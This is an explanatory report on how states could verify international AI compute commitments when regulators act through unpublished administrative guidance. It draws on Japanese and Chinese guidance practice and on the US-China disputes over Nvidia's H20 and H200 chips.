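# Verifying international compute commitments when states regulate through unpublished administrative guidance

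## AI computing power and rules that are not published

Compute commitments are promises between states about the processing power behind artificial intelligence. They cover how many specialised chips a country holds, who may buy them, and what its large data centres may run. To verify such a promise, one party needs evidence that the other is keeping it. This involves finding the chips and learning what they are used for. But where officials steer firms through telephone calls, meetings, letters to single companies, and licences that are delayed or never issued, a foreign government may be unable to read the rule it wants to check compliance with.

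As of December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have no publicly known agreement that limits compute. Research on how a state would check such a limit therefore has to rely on proposals and on precedents from other fields, such as trade law and nuclear arms control.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

"Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips that carry out many simple calculations at once; the best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, which have the electricity, cooling and fast internal network the chips need to work together on one problem. In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well; one such effort is called a training run. In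 inference, the finished model answers requests.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H200 in a number format common in training, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day if it achieves 40 per cent of that peak. At that rate, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and ten chips reach 10²² FLOP in the same time.

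Training compute totals, measured in FLOP, can serve as legal thresholds because developers can calculate them before training begins and because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. However, the link between compute and capability is loose. Better algorithms and data make models trained with the same number of FLOP more capable each year, so a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable models.

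Negotiators focus on hardware mainly because software is so hard to monitor. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy the file across a border, and people can share a better training method in conversation. Chips, however, have to be manufactured, shipped and supplied with power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development takes thousands of them, and that their supply chain is concentrated.

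The arithmetic above shows that smaller runs need few chips, so lowering a threshold weakens the case that runs are easy to observe. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since customers rent computing power over the internet. The US Commerce Department addressed this gap in November 2026 by tightening China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

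### What a state could promise

A compute commitment could take several forms, and each calls for different evidence. The examples here are invented.

| Promise | Example | What the other state would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips | At most 500,000 advanced AI chips in the country | How many chips there are, including any that nobody declared |
| Cap on training runs | No run above 10²⁵ FLOP | What the large data centres are computing, and for how long |
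| Conditions on sales and re-exports | No resale of imported chips to third countries | Who holds each chip after the first sale |
| Access for inspectors | Visits to any data centre above a certain power | Whether the list of sites is full, and whether visits go ahead |
| Market access | Domestic firms may buy foreign chips freely | Whether any official discourages them from buying |

Unlike breaches of the other commitments, a breach of market access leaves nothing to find in a warehouse, because it consists of purchases that were never made.

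The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, combines several of these promises. It is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues argue for caution because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a limit set too high could end in catastrophe. Readers who doubt the danger will find the limits too strict, and Scher and colleagues themselves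 list lost benefits from AI and costs to industry among the draft's drawbacks.

Verification in the draft relies mainly on chips. States would first locate existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory onwards so that none went missing. Then they would monitor the chips in use, beginning with whether a given group of chips is training a new model or only running an old one. The United States and China would lead the arrangement through an executive council, and each would keep independent means of checking the other. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this does not exist.

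The draft also assumes that governments will act through law. It requires chip owners to report and relies on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research. A government that manages its technology firms by private instruction could agree to the same numbers and implement them through instructions that no outsider can read.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks between Washington and Beijing have focused on how AI systems behave and are used, and have barely addressed how much hardware each side is allowed to have. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from July 2026, described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding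 on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026 also produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The two governments announced them in separate texts. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". The texts are otherwise the same in substance and give few details. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the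 other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* had reported days after the visit that Trump did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because he said it would hurt American companies.

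The next round of the dialogue, which grew out of the trade negotiations that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads, was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported beforehand that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI and that they had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

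Bessent described a firmer result in remarks carried by AsiaOne, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Within a single interview, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of "major" operations, a much narrower promise. No joint text on the point appears to be public, so an outsider cannot tell which version the presidents accepted, if they settled on one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

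None of this is a compute commitment. The Shenzhen summit brought no new agreement on advanced technology, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither government appears to have published results from the November round of the dialogue. AI chips and export controls were still in dispute, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), with the two presidents due to meet again in Miami in December.

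The United States has been setting its chip controls unilaterally. The Commerce Department announced its latest restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Washington can tighten or drop these controls without breaking a promise to Beijing.

### Licences and official discretion

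A licence is official permission for a transaction that the law otherwise forbids. An export licence allows a seller to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad, and an import licence allows a buyer to bring them in. The published rules usually state which goods need a licence, which office decides, and some broad grounds for refusal, such as national security. Officials decide each application within those grounds, so someone reading the rules can tell which sales need a licence but learns much less about which will be approved.

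That gap lets a ministry enforce a rule it never publishes. Suppose a country's law requires an import licence for every advanced chip and allows the ministry to refuse on security grounds. The ministry privately decides that foreign chips should make up no more than half of any firm's purchases. Instead of issuing a regulation, it approves applications from firms within the limit and leaves the rest unanswered. When a firm calls to ask about the delay, an official remarks that its share of domestic chips looks rather low. After a few such conversations the whole industry knows the rule, though the law has not changed. A firm that is still waiting has not been refused, so it may have no decision to appeal against, and its foreign supplier's government has no document to complain about.

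Someone who could see every application and its outcome might be able to infer the rule. Trade statistics alone would not be enough, because low chip imports could also result from high prices, weak demand or a real preference for local products. A state can also use the same discretion to loosen a rule. If it has promised to keep a technology from certain buyers, it can leave its published ban in place and license exceptions one by one.

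### Three questions about an unpublished rule

In a hypothetical case, a state called Northland promises that its firms will together hold no more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. An official in its industry ministry telephones the five largest data-centre operators and asks each to stop at 20,000, but Northland passes no law. The call is administrative guidance, which is a request, warning or suggestion that officials use to try to change what firms do without legally binding them. Another state, Southland, now faces three questions, and evidence that helps answer one may be of little use for the others.

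**What is the rule?** Southland knows what was promised but not what officials told firms by telephone. The limit of 20,000 may leave out chips that an operator rents abroad. The official may have said "for the time being", or may never have rung a sixth firm that was small last year and is large now. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and how the two countries might then verify them. A telephone call gives the other side very little to turn into such a claim. Bessent gave two versions of the military understanding in one interview, which shows how quickly the scope of a spoken promise can become unclear, even when the speaker is describing it in public.

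A company's purchases may not show whether it is following state guidance. One of the five operators stops buying at 20,000 chips, either because the ministry asked it to or perhaps because it ran out of money. Another buys 35,000, and Northland replies that it made a request which a private company chose to ignore. The same doubt already arises in real trade. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. From outside, the order book would look much the same whether firms or officials had decided against buying.

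It can also be hard to tell which official speaks for the state. Asia Society found that in both the United States and China, the bodies that understand advanced models tend not to be the ones with authority. It counted at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and services with a stake in the matter. In the United States, Bessent voiced differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down in November.

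To check whether the rule is followed, Southland needs to know how many chips there are, where they are, and what they run. It could find this out without learning anything about the calls. A count of 90,000 would show that Northland was keeping its promise, but Southland wouldn't know what was holding the number down or whether it would stay there once prices fell. Southland could learn what the rule was and who made it from a recording of all five calls, but it still wouldn't know what was in the buildings.

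How much each question matters depends on what was promised. Northland promised a number, so a reliable count would mostly be enough, and Southland could manage without knowing who called whom. If Northland had instead promised to let its firms buy Southland's chips freely, a count would settle very little, and the dispute would depend on what the official said and why the firms complied.

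## What administrative guidance is and why firms follow it

The Northland official who telephones five data-centre operators is using administrative guidance, a method that Japan defines in statute. The term began as officials' jargon, and *Administrative Guidance* (Nakagawa 1998) dates its popularity to press coverage in the 1960s and 1970s. During the 1973 oil embargo, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which oversaw much of Japanese industry, informally directed the major oil companies on prices and output. Scholars have argued ever since about why companies followed such requests and how often they did so.

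### The definition in Japanese law

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, defines guidance as an act by which an administrative body asks specified persons to do something, or to refrain from it, to achieve an administrative aim. The act must fall within the body's own field of responsibility and must not amount to a "disposition", the Act's term for an exercise of public authority such as refusing a licence. Nakagawa explains that no statute has to set out the policy behind the request. A ministry responsible for data centres could therefore ask operators to limit their chips even if parliament had never passed a law about chips.

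Under the Act, officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and must not treat a firm worse for refusing. They must tell the firm what they want, why they want it and who is responsible, and a firm that receives the request orally can ask for all this in writing. A ministry that plans to make the same request to several firms must first draw up and publish common guidelines.

If Northland had this law and obeyed it, Southland could probably read the rule on chips, because the official made the same request to five firms. But the Act excuses officials from publishing guidelines or putting a request in writing where this would cause "extraordinary administrative inconvenience". Only the recipient can ask for the written version, not a rival firm or a foreign government. The protections also don't cover guidance from prefectures and cities, or requests for information, which would presumably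 include asking an operator how many chips it owns.

In 2005, Parliament amended the Act to introduce public comment on draft rules, including common guidelines, but exempted guidelines that a ministry does not make public. A 2014 amendment, included in a later version from Japanese Law Translation, addressed veiled threats by requiring an official who mentions a power over a firm's permits to name the legal provision, state its conditions and explain why the case meets them. A firm can also ask a ministry to suspend guidance that it considers unlawful, but only if a statute provides for the guidance and the guidance is meant to correct a violation. This right would not cover a request with no statutory basis, like the one in Northland.

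*Dismantling the "Developmental State"?*, Ginsburg's comparison of Japan and South Korea, found that the Act mostly restated existing law and had a marginal effect in its first years. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, opened a hotline for companies with complaints under the Act. It received 72 in the first year, and only five companies took theirs further. One was a gas supplier that MITI had refused, without any legal ground, a larger sales area. The ministry backed down after the publicity. The low number of complaints could mean that officials were behaving well or that companies were afraid to accuse them.

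### Requests, orders and recommendations

Small changes to the Northland case would turn the guidance into a binding order or soft law. If a statute allowed the ministry to order each operator to stop at 20,000 chips and to fine those that went over, the instruction would be a binding order. If the ministry instead put the same figure on its website as advice to the whole industry, where Southland could read it, the figure would be soft law, meaning a published standard without binding force.

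The five operators might also settle on 20,000 among themselves, which would be self-regulation. If the official called to ask what they planned to buy, without trying to change their plans, the call would be informal consultation.

In practice, officials and companies sometimes make a rule together. Nakagawa describes how Japanese officials handled licences for cable television. By law, they were supposed to choose the best applicant, but they often asked the potential applicants to agree among themselves on one candidate and then gave that company the licence. Frank Upham, an American scholar of Japanese law, called this kind of arrangement "privatized regulation".

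### How a request gains force

Yamamoto's *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, a study of when guidance becomes unlawful, points out that a Japanese firm is legally free to ignore guidance but finds it hard to refuse in practice, even when it objects. One reason is that the official making the request may control something else the firm needs, which puts pressure on the firm even if nobody mentions it. Ginsburg gives the example of a company that declines a ministry's suggestion to join a voluntary export agreement and, some months later, lacks a crucial permit for a factory at home.

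Such a threat can work even if the firm thinks it unlikely to be carried out. A hypothetical operator could earn $10 million by buying chips above the requested limit, but it is also waiting for permission to connect a new data centre to the grid, which is worth $200 million to it. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing the connection by refusing, its expected loss is $20 million. That exceeds the $10 million gain, so it complies. The ministry then has no reason to retaliate, and an outsider looking for punished firms will find none.

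Refusing guidance is riskier for a firm that deals with its regulator repeatedly. A firm that expects to need permits for decades has to consider its later applications as well as the current one, whereas a company about to leave the market has little to lose. Officials also learn about a firm's output, suppliers and stocks from licence applications and inspections, so they can tell whether it has complied and where a delay would hurt it.

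Competitors apply pressure too. A limit on purchases or output costs a firm less if its rivals also follow it, so firms that comply have good reason to report any that do not. In some cases the firms themselves wanted the limit and asked the ministry to back it.

Firms also follow guidance because they are unsure what officials may lawfully do. Broad statutes leave it unclear whether a ministry could refuse a firm's next permit and whether a court would step in. Ginsburg cites Asian Development Bank figures showing that Japanese courts reversed the agency in only 1.8 per cent of administrative cases in 1975 and 4.4 per cent in 1990. These figures cover all administrative lawsuits, so they give only a rough idea of a firm's chances in a dispute over guidance.

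### Strong officials or weak ones?

Scholars have long disputed whether guidance shows the strength of the Japanese state or its weakness. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued for strength in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He described a "developmental state" in which capable officials planned economic growth and steered private firms towards it. He thought MITI could do this largely because it controlled the foreign currency that manufacturers needed for imports. Upham argued in 1987 that vague trade statutes let MITI press firms on unrelated matters, and that the courts barely restrained it.

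John Haley, a legal scholar, drew the opposite conclusion from the same informality. As Ginsburg summarises him, Japanese agencies had an ambitious economic mission but rather weak legal powers of coercion, so they had to rely on informal means. Such officials need firms' consent, and firms can ask for something in return. Negotiation was also central to Michael Young's 1984 work on building disputes. He described how officials used their position to bring private parties to a settlement, and how courts gave them some room to do so.

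Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, reject the view that officials were powerful. They argue that Japanese voters chose politicians who opposed economic planning, and that those politicians did not give MITI the subsidies or penalties it would have needed to change what firms produced.

Cases in which firms refused guidance can test these accounts. If Johnson and Upham are right, a defiant firm should usually lose. If Haley is right, it should be able to bargain for better terms, and if Miwa and Ramseyer are right, it should get its way.

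### Sumitomo Metals, 1965

The most famous refusal came from Sumitomo Metals, one of Japan's six major steelmakers. Demand for steel had fallen, and in July 1965 the six companies agreed to hold production to 90 per cent of the rate between October 1964 and March 1965. They took their plan to MITI because a private agreement would not have bound them and might have led to antitrust prosecution. They hoped the ministry's support would solve both problems.

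Sumitomo went along reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others, so it wanted exports left out of the quotas. In November it announced it would no longer cooperate. MITI told it to cut production and threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

In most English-language accounts, including Johnson's and Upham's, Sumitomo gave in. Upham wrote that its president visited the heads of the other steelmakers in December to promise cooperation, and he considered the company to have won only a minor concession. Miwa and Ramseyer read Japanese newspapers from the time and concluded that Sumitomo had won.

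Their strongest evidence is that MITI's threat over coal would not have hurt Sumitomo soon. MITI went on allocating Sumitomo all the coal it needed to produce its quota. The company wanted to produce about 10 per cent more than that and had two months' supply of coal in reserve, enough to cover the extra production for some 20 months. It could also have imported pig iron, which needed no permission.

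The settlement came in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for October to December by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry disregarded the exports and deducted only the remaining 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. That August, with demand rising again, Sumitomo announced that it would ignore any limits that continued into October. MITI ended the limits within days, a month before they were due to expire.

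These details are hard to reconcile with a surrender. But Miwa and Ramseyer overstate Sumitomo's victory, since the company accepted a 33,000-ton deduction and returned to a cartel it had announced it was leaving. Haley's account fits best. He wrote that Sumitomo forced MITI to withdraw the coal threat and increase the company's share of production. Miwa and Ramseyer credit him as one of only two Western scholars they found who had described the outcome correctly.

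The case also makes it harder to say who made the rule. MITI gave the order, but the limit came from the steelmakers, and five of them wanted it enforced against the sixth. We cannot tell from one dispute how often firms refused. Newspapers covered Sumitomo because it fought in public, and a company that quietly did as MITI asked would have left much less of a record.

### The withheld building permit

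A builder's dispute with Tokyo gave the courts a chance to define the limits of administrative guidance. In October 1972 the company applied for confirmation that a planned building met the legal requirements. The law gave the responsible official 21 days to answer and almost no discretion. Neighbours objected to the building, and in December the city's mediators asked the company to settle amicably with them. The company held more than ten meetings with the neighbours while its application was pending.

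On 15 February 1973 Tokyo published a plan for new height restrictions, due to take effect on 19 April. It also decided to ask builders with pending applications to redesign their projects, and to withhold confirmation until they had settled with the neighbours. The company saw that further talks might last until the restrictions took effect and forced it to change the building, so on 1 March it filed a formal complaint demanding a decision.

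The Supreme Court of Japan ruled in 1985 that the delay became unlawful on that day. While a builder was cooperating voluntarily, officials could hold back the confirmation for a reasonable time in the hope of a settlement. Once the builder sincerely and clearly refused to continue on those terms, officials had to decide on the confirmation, unless special circumstances made the refusal contrary to society's sense of justice. Tokyo had to pay damages for the delay after 1 March.

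Yamamoto notes that Japanese courts and most scholars treat guidance as an "exercise of public authority" when the state's liability is at issue, even though the recipient is free to ignore the guidance. That is why the company could claim damages. In 1988, a trade panel took a comparable view of Japan's requests to its chip makers.

The ruling still left officials some leverage. A delay becomes unlawful only after the firm has made its refusal clear, so the firm must openly defy the officials who will handle its next application. This builder also waited twelve years for the final judgment. In 1982, the Supreme Court of Japan had dismissed an appeal over a Tokyo ward's delay of about five months in approving special vehicles for a building project. The ward feared a violent clash between the builder's side and local residents.

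Other cases went against officials more decisively. The courts convicted the mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, of a crime for refusing to supply water to a developer who would not contribute to local schools. In 1969 a Tokyo court found that MITI had acted unlawfully by refusing to license equipment for trade fairs in China. The ministry had wanted to respect COCOM, an unofficial agreement among US allies to keep sensitive technology from communist countries, but the court held that the statute allowed refusals only for direct economic reasons.

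Miwa and Ramseyer conclude from such cases that Japanese courts strictly limited official discretion. They also argue that following guidance could itself be a crime, citing the oil companies convicted of fixing prices under MITI's supervision in the 1970s. Nakagawa reads the Supreme Court's 1984 judgment in that case more carefully. The court accepted that companies could escape liability if they had merely followed legally appropriate guidance in an emergency. The oil companies lost because they had gone further and agreed on exact prices among themselves.

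The building cases are also a doubtful guide to how MITI's industries behaved. A developer may need a particular city's approval only once, while a steelmaker deals with the same ministry for decades. Nakagawa noted in 1998 that requests like MITI's, for cooperation with a policy not set out in any statute, were thought to be common in national economic regulation, but that the courts had not yet made a substantial ruling on one in that field. The case law shows that firms willing to sue could often win, but not how many thought suing was worth the trouble.

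### Window guidance in China

Chinese officials use a similar method called window guidance. The phrase comes from the Bank of Japan, which used to tell commercial banks how much to lend. *To Guide or not to Guide?* (Chen, Funke and colleagues, 2017) dates the Chinese version to 1998 and describes it as an informal tool of banking regulation. In late 2016 and early 2017, for example, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, directed commercial banks to reduce mortgage lending because house prices were rising too fast. The banks had some freedom over how quickly and how fully they met their targets.

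Regulators also use window guidance to influence who gets credit. Dikau and Volz (2023), in *Out of the window?*, studied the central bank's quarterly monetary policy reports and the banking regulator's annual reports from 2001 to 2020. They found that both institutions encouraged lending to priority sectors and discouraged lending to others, including heavily polluting industries. They call this method "benevolent compulsion". Their evidence came from official reports, so window guidance is evidently not always secret, but a general aim in an annual report reveals much less than the instruction a particular bank received.

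It is harder to establish whether the guidance changed what banks did, since mortgage lending, like chip purchases, can fall for other reasons. Chen and colleagues added commercial banks and window guidance to a mathematical model of the whole economy to study whether guidance could stabilise the economy. The model can show what would happen if banks responded as its equations assume, but it can't show which banks actually complied.

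Comparing banks under strict instructions with similar banks under looser ones, before and after the call, would provide more direct evidence. Looking at lending in the same cities would help separate the effect of the guidance from changes in local demand. But researchers would need to know which bank received which instruction, and regulators have little reason to tell them.

Window guidance has spread beyond banking, and Chinese regulators also have other informal tools. They circulate internal documents to lower offices or selected companies, and they summon executives to regulatory talks (*yuetan*). In November 2020 four financial regulators summoned the leaders of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, and a day later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering. The regulators announced that the meeting had taken place but said almost nothing about what was discussed.

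A filing requirement can also work as an approval. In principle, filing (*bei'an*) only notifies the authorities. But if a company can't start business until officials accept its filing, and they can decline it or keep asking for changes, they decide whether the company may start. Filing has worked much like this since 2023 for generative AI services offered to the Chinese public, with developers waiting for the internet regulator to clear their filings before launch. Instructions about AI chips have reportedly also gone through several informal channels since 2024.

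China has rules against secret regulation. A 2018 notice from the General Office of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, requires agencies to publish normative documents, which rank below laws and regulations but apply generally and affect the rights and duties of citizens and companies. The notice forbids agencies to issue them as internal documents or to rely on unpublished ones. Officials can still give guidance by telephoning a single bank without publishing anything, because such a call is not a normative document.

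A duty to publish may even make such calls more attractive. Ginsburg suggested that Japan's 1993 Act, which set new procedures for guidance, might lead officials to turn to some other informal method under a different name.

### Binding letters that nobody publishes

An instruction can be secret without being informal. The US Commerce Department, for example, can send a company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain exports that the general rules would allow without one. Published regulations create this power and list the grounds for using it, such as the risk that a product will serve a foreign military. The letter applies those regulations to a particular company and may name products, buyers or countries. In some cases officials can give the notice orally, but they must confirm it in writing within two working days.

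A company that receives the letter and exports without a licence breaks the law, just as it would by breaching a published regulation. A competitor that has received no letter may be free to keep selling a similar product. Someone who reads only the published rules would therefore get the company's obligations wrong.

Whether an instruction binds a firm and whether outsiders can read it are thus separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

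| | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | A US export regulation that applies to every seller | An is-informed letter to one chip company |
| **Non-binding** | Common guidelines under Japan's 1993 Act | A Chinese central bank official's call asking a bank to lend less |

An instruction can move from one cell to another. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and the company told its investors a few days later. The Commerce Department published a general rule covering such chips on 7 October. For the roughly six weeks in between, outsiders had to rely mainly on what Nvidia and other affected companies chose, or were obliged, to disclose about the restriction's coverage.

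## Unpublished instructions on AI chips and data centres since 2024

After the United States published its limits on chip exports, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell below them. The most important was the H20, which went on sale there in 2024. Anyone could compare its specifications with the regulation and see that it needed no licence. But by April 2025 the US and Chinese governments had both acted against it without publishing a rule.

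### Two governments and the H20

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had used window guidance to discourage companies from buying the H20. Its anonymous sources described the guidance as advice rather than a ban. Beijing wanted to help domestic chipmakers without crippling its own AI developers.

Nvidia's accounts show little sign that buyers held back. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $10.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the next. But these figures cover all Nvidia's products, and sales might have risen faster without the advice. Some companies may also have bought early because they expected one government or the other to stop them later.

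On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It became public on 15 April, when Nvidia disclosed it in a US securities filing and warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. According to Reuters, Nvidia had not warned some of its major Chinese customers, who were still expecting deliveries.

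This time the effect on sales was clear. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter took effect and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. In the following quarter it sold no H20s to customers in China.

The US government then changed its policy, again mostly without publishing what it had decided. Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant licences, and the government issued the first ones in August. Officials also indicated that they expected 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring this. The government was asking for money without any published rule while it decided the company's licence applications, which comes close to administrative guidance.

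On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in its H20 chip. Chinese authorities approached the chip's buyers less publicly. Bloomberg reported in August that they had sent firms notices asking why they bought H20s instead of domestic chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems. The notices discouraged use of the H20 most strongly in government and national security work.

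Most of this consisted of questions, which even the protections in Japan's 1993 Act would not have covered. But a firm that has to justify each purchase to its regulator can guess which answer the regulator prefers.

Nvidia soon told several suppliers to stop work on the H20, according to The Information and Reuters. It sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and Kress blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders. The notices probably explain much of the collapse, but the American licences were new and the 15 per cent payment was still unsettled, which may also have reduced sales.

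### An unwanted card, or a forbidden one?

The Financial Times reported on 17 September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he was disappointed. He evidently took the report seriously, but his reaction did not show what the regulator had told the companies.

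A day earlier, Reuters had reported a different reason for the lack of orders. Its sources said that large Chinese firms thought the card was expensive for its performance, and that they could buy a banned Nvidia card on the grey market for less than half the price.

Both reports could be true, since a firm that has already decided against a product loses nothing by obeying an instruction not to buy it. But the testing points towards an instruction. The Financial Times' sources said that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of cards and had begun testing them with server suppliers before telling those suppliers to stop. One company might abandon its tests because the cards were poor value, but price would be a less likely explanation if several did so in the same week. The suppliers' dated records could show whether that happened.

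### Foreign chips in state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance requiring new data centres that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

The report relied on two anonymous sources and did not specify which regulator had issued the guidance or whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. A foreign government could find these gaps as troublesome as having no information. It would know of a 30 per cent threshold but not whether officials measured it by money spent, floor space or installed equipment, or which office to ask.

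An instruction to remove chips from a data centre should leave physical and financial traces that a telephone call about future orders would not, such as resale offers, amended tenders and unfinished halls. Reuters reported that some projects had already stopped. To link a project to the guidance, an investigator would still need to know that it had state funding and when work had reached each stage.

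### The H200 and the word "necessary"

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and the United States barred its sale to China until President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published the terms. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Chinese buyer needed export compliance procedures that included customer screening, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which let Washington charge a 25 per cent tariff on them.

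Officials still had discretion after the rule was published. Nvidia has described its licences as carrying "strict conditions and limited volumes" without saying what the conditions are. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, two identical applications under the same published rule could have been treated differently depending on when his staff received them.

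China began issuing instructions before the United States had published its terms. In early January, The Information reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to pause H200 orders while it decided what to do. A week later, according to Reuters, customs officials told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. Other officials summoned companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary, without defining "necessary". The Information's sources gave university research as an example, but it was unclear whether a cloud company's shortage of computing power would count.

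At the end of January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, but by May it was reporting that no H200s had been delivered. Perhaps the approvals carried conditions that buyers couldn't meet, or officials changed their minds. Reuters's sources may also have mistaken a plan for a decision.

The instructions became more specific in the summer. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s if they specified how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. The chips were for training, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

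In August, two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips. According to the report, as relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and said they could ship those chips to Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, also reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

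Instructions of this kind may change where a company's chips are located without changing how many it owns. The total counted towards a treaty cap would then depend on whether the treaty covered chips in mainland China or chips under Chinese ownership.

### Purchases and customs clearance in December 2026

Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports of the H200 when Reuters last reported on them in November. Two people said that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, did not respond to questions.

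Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ended 25 October. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

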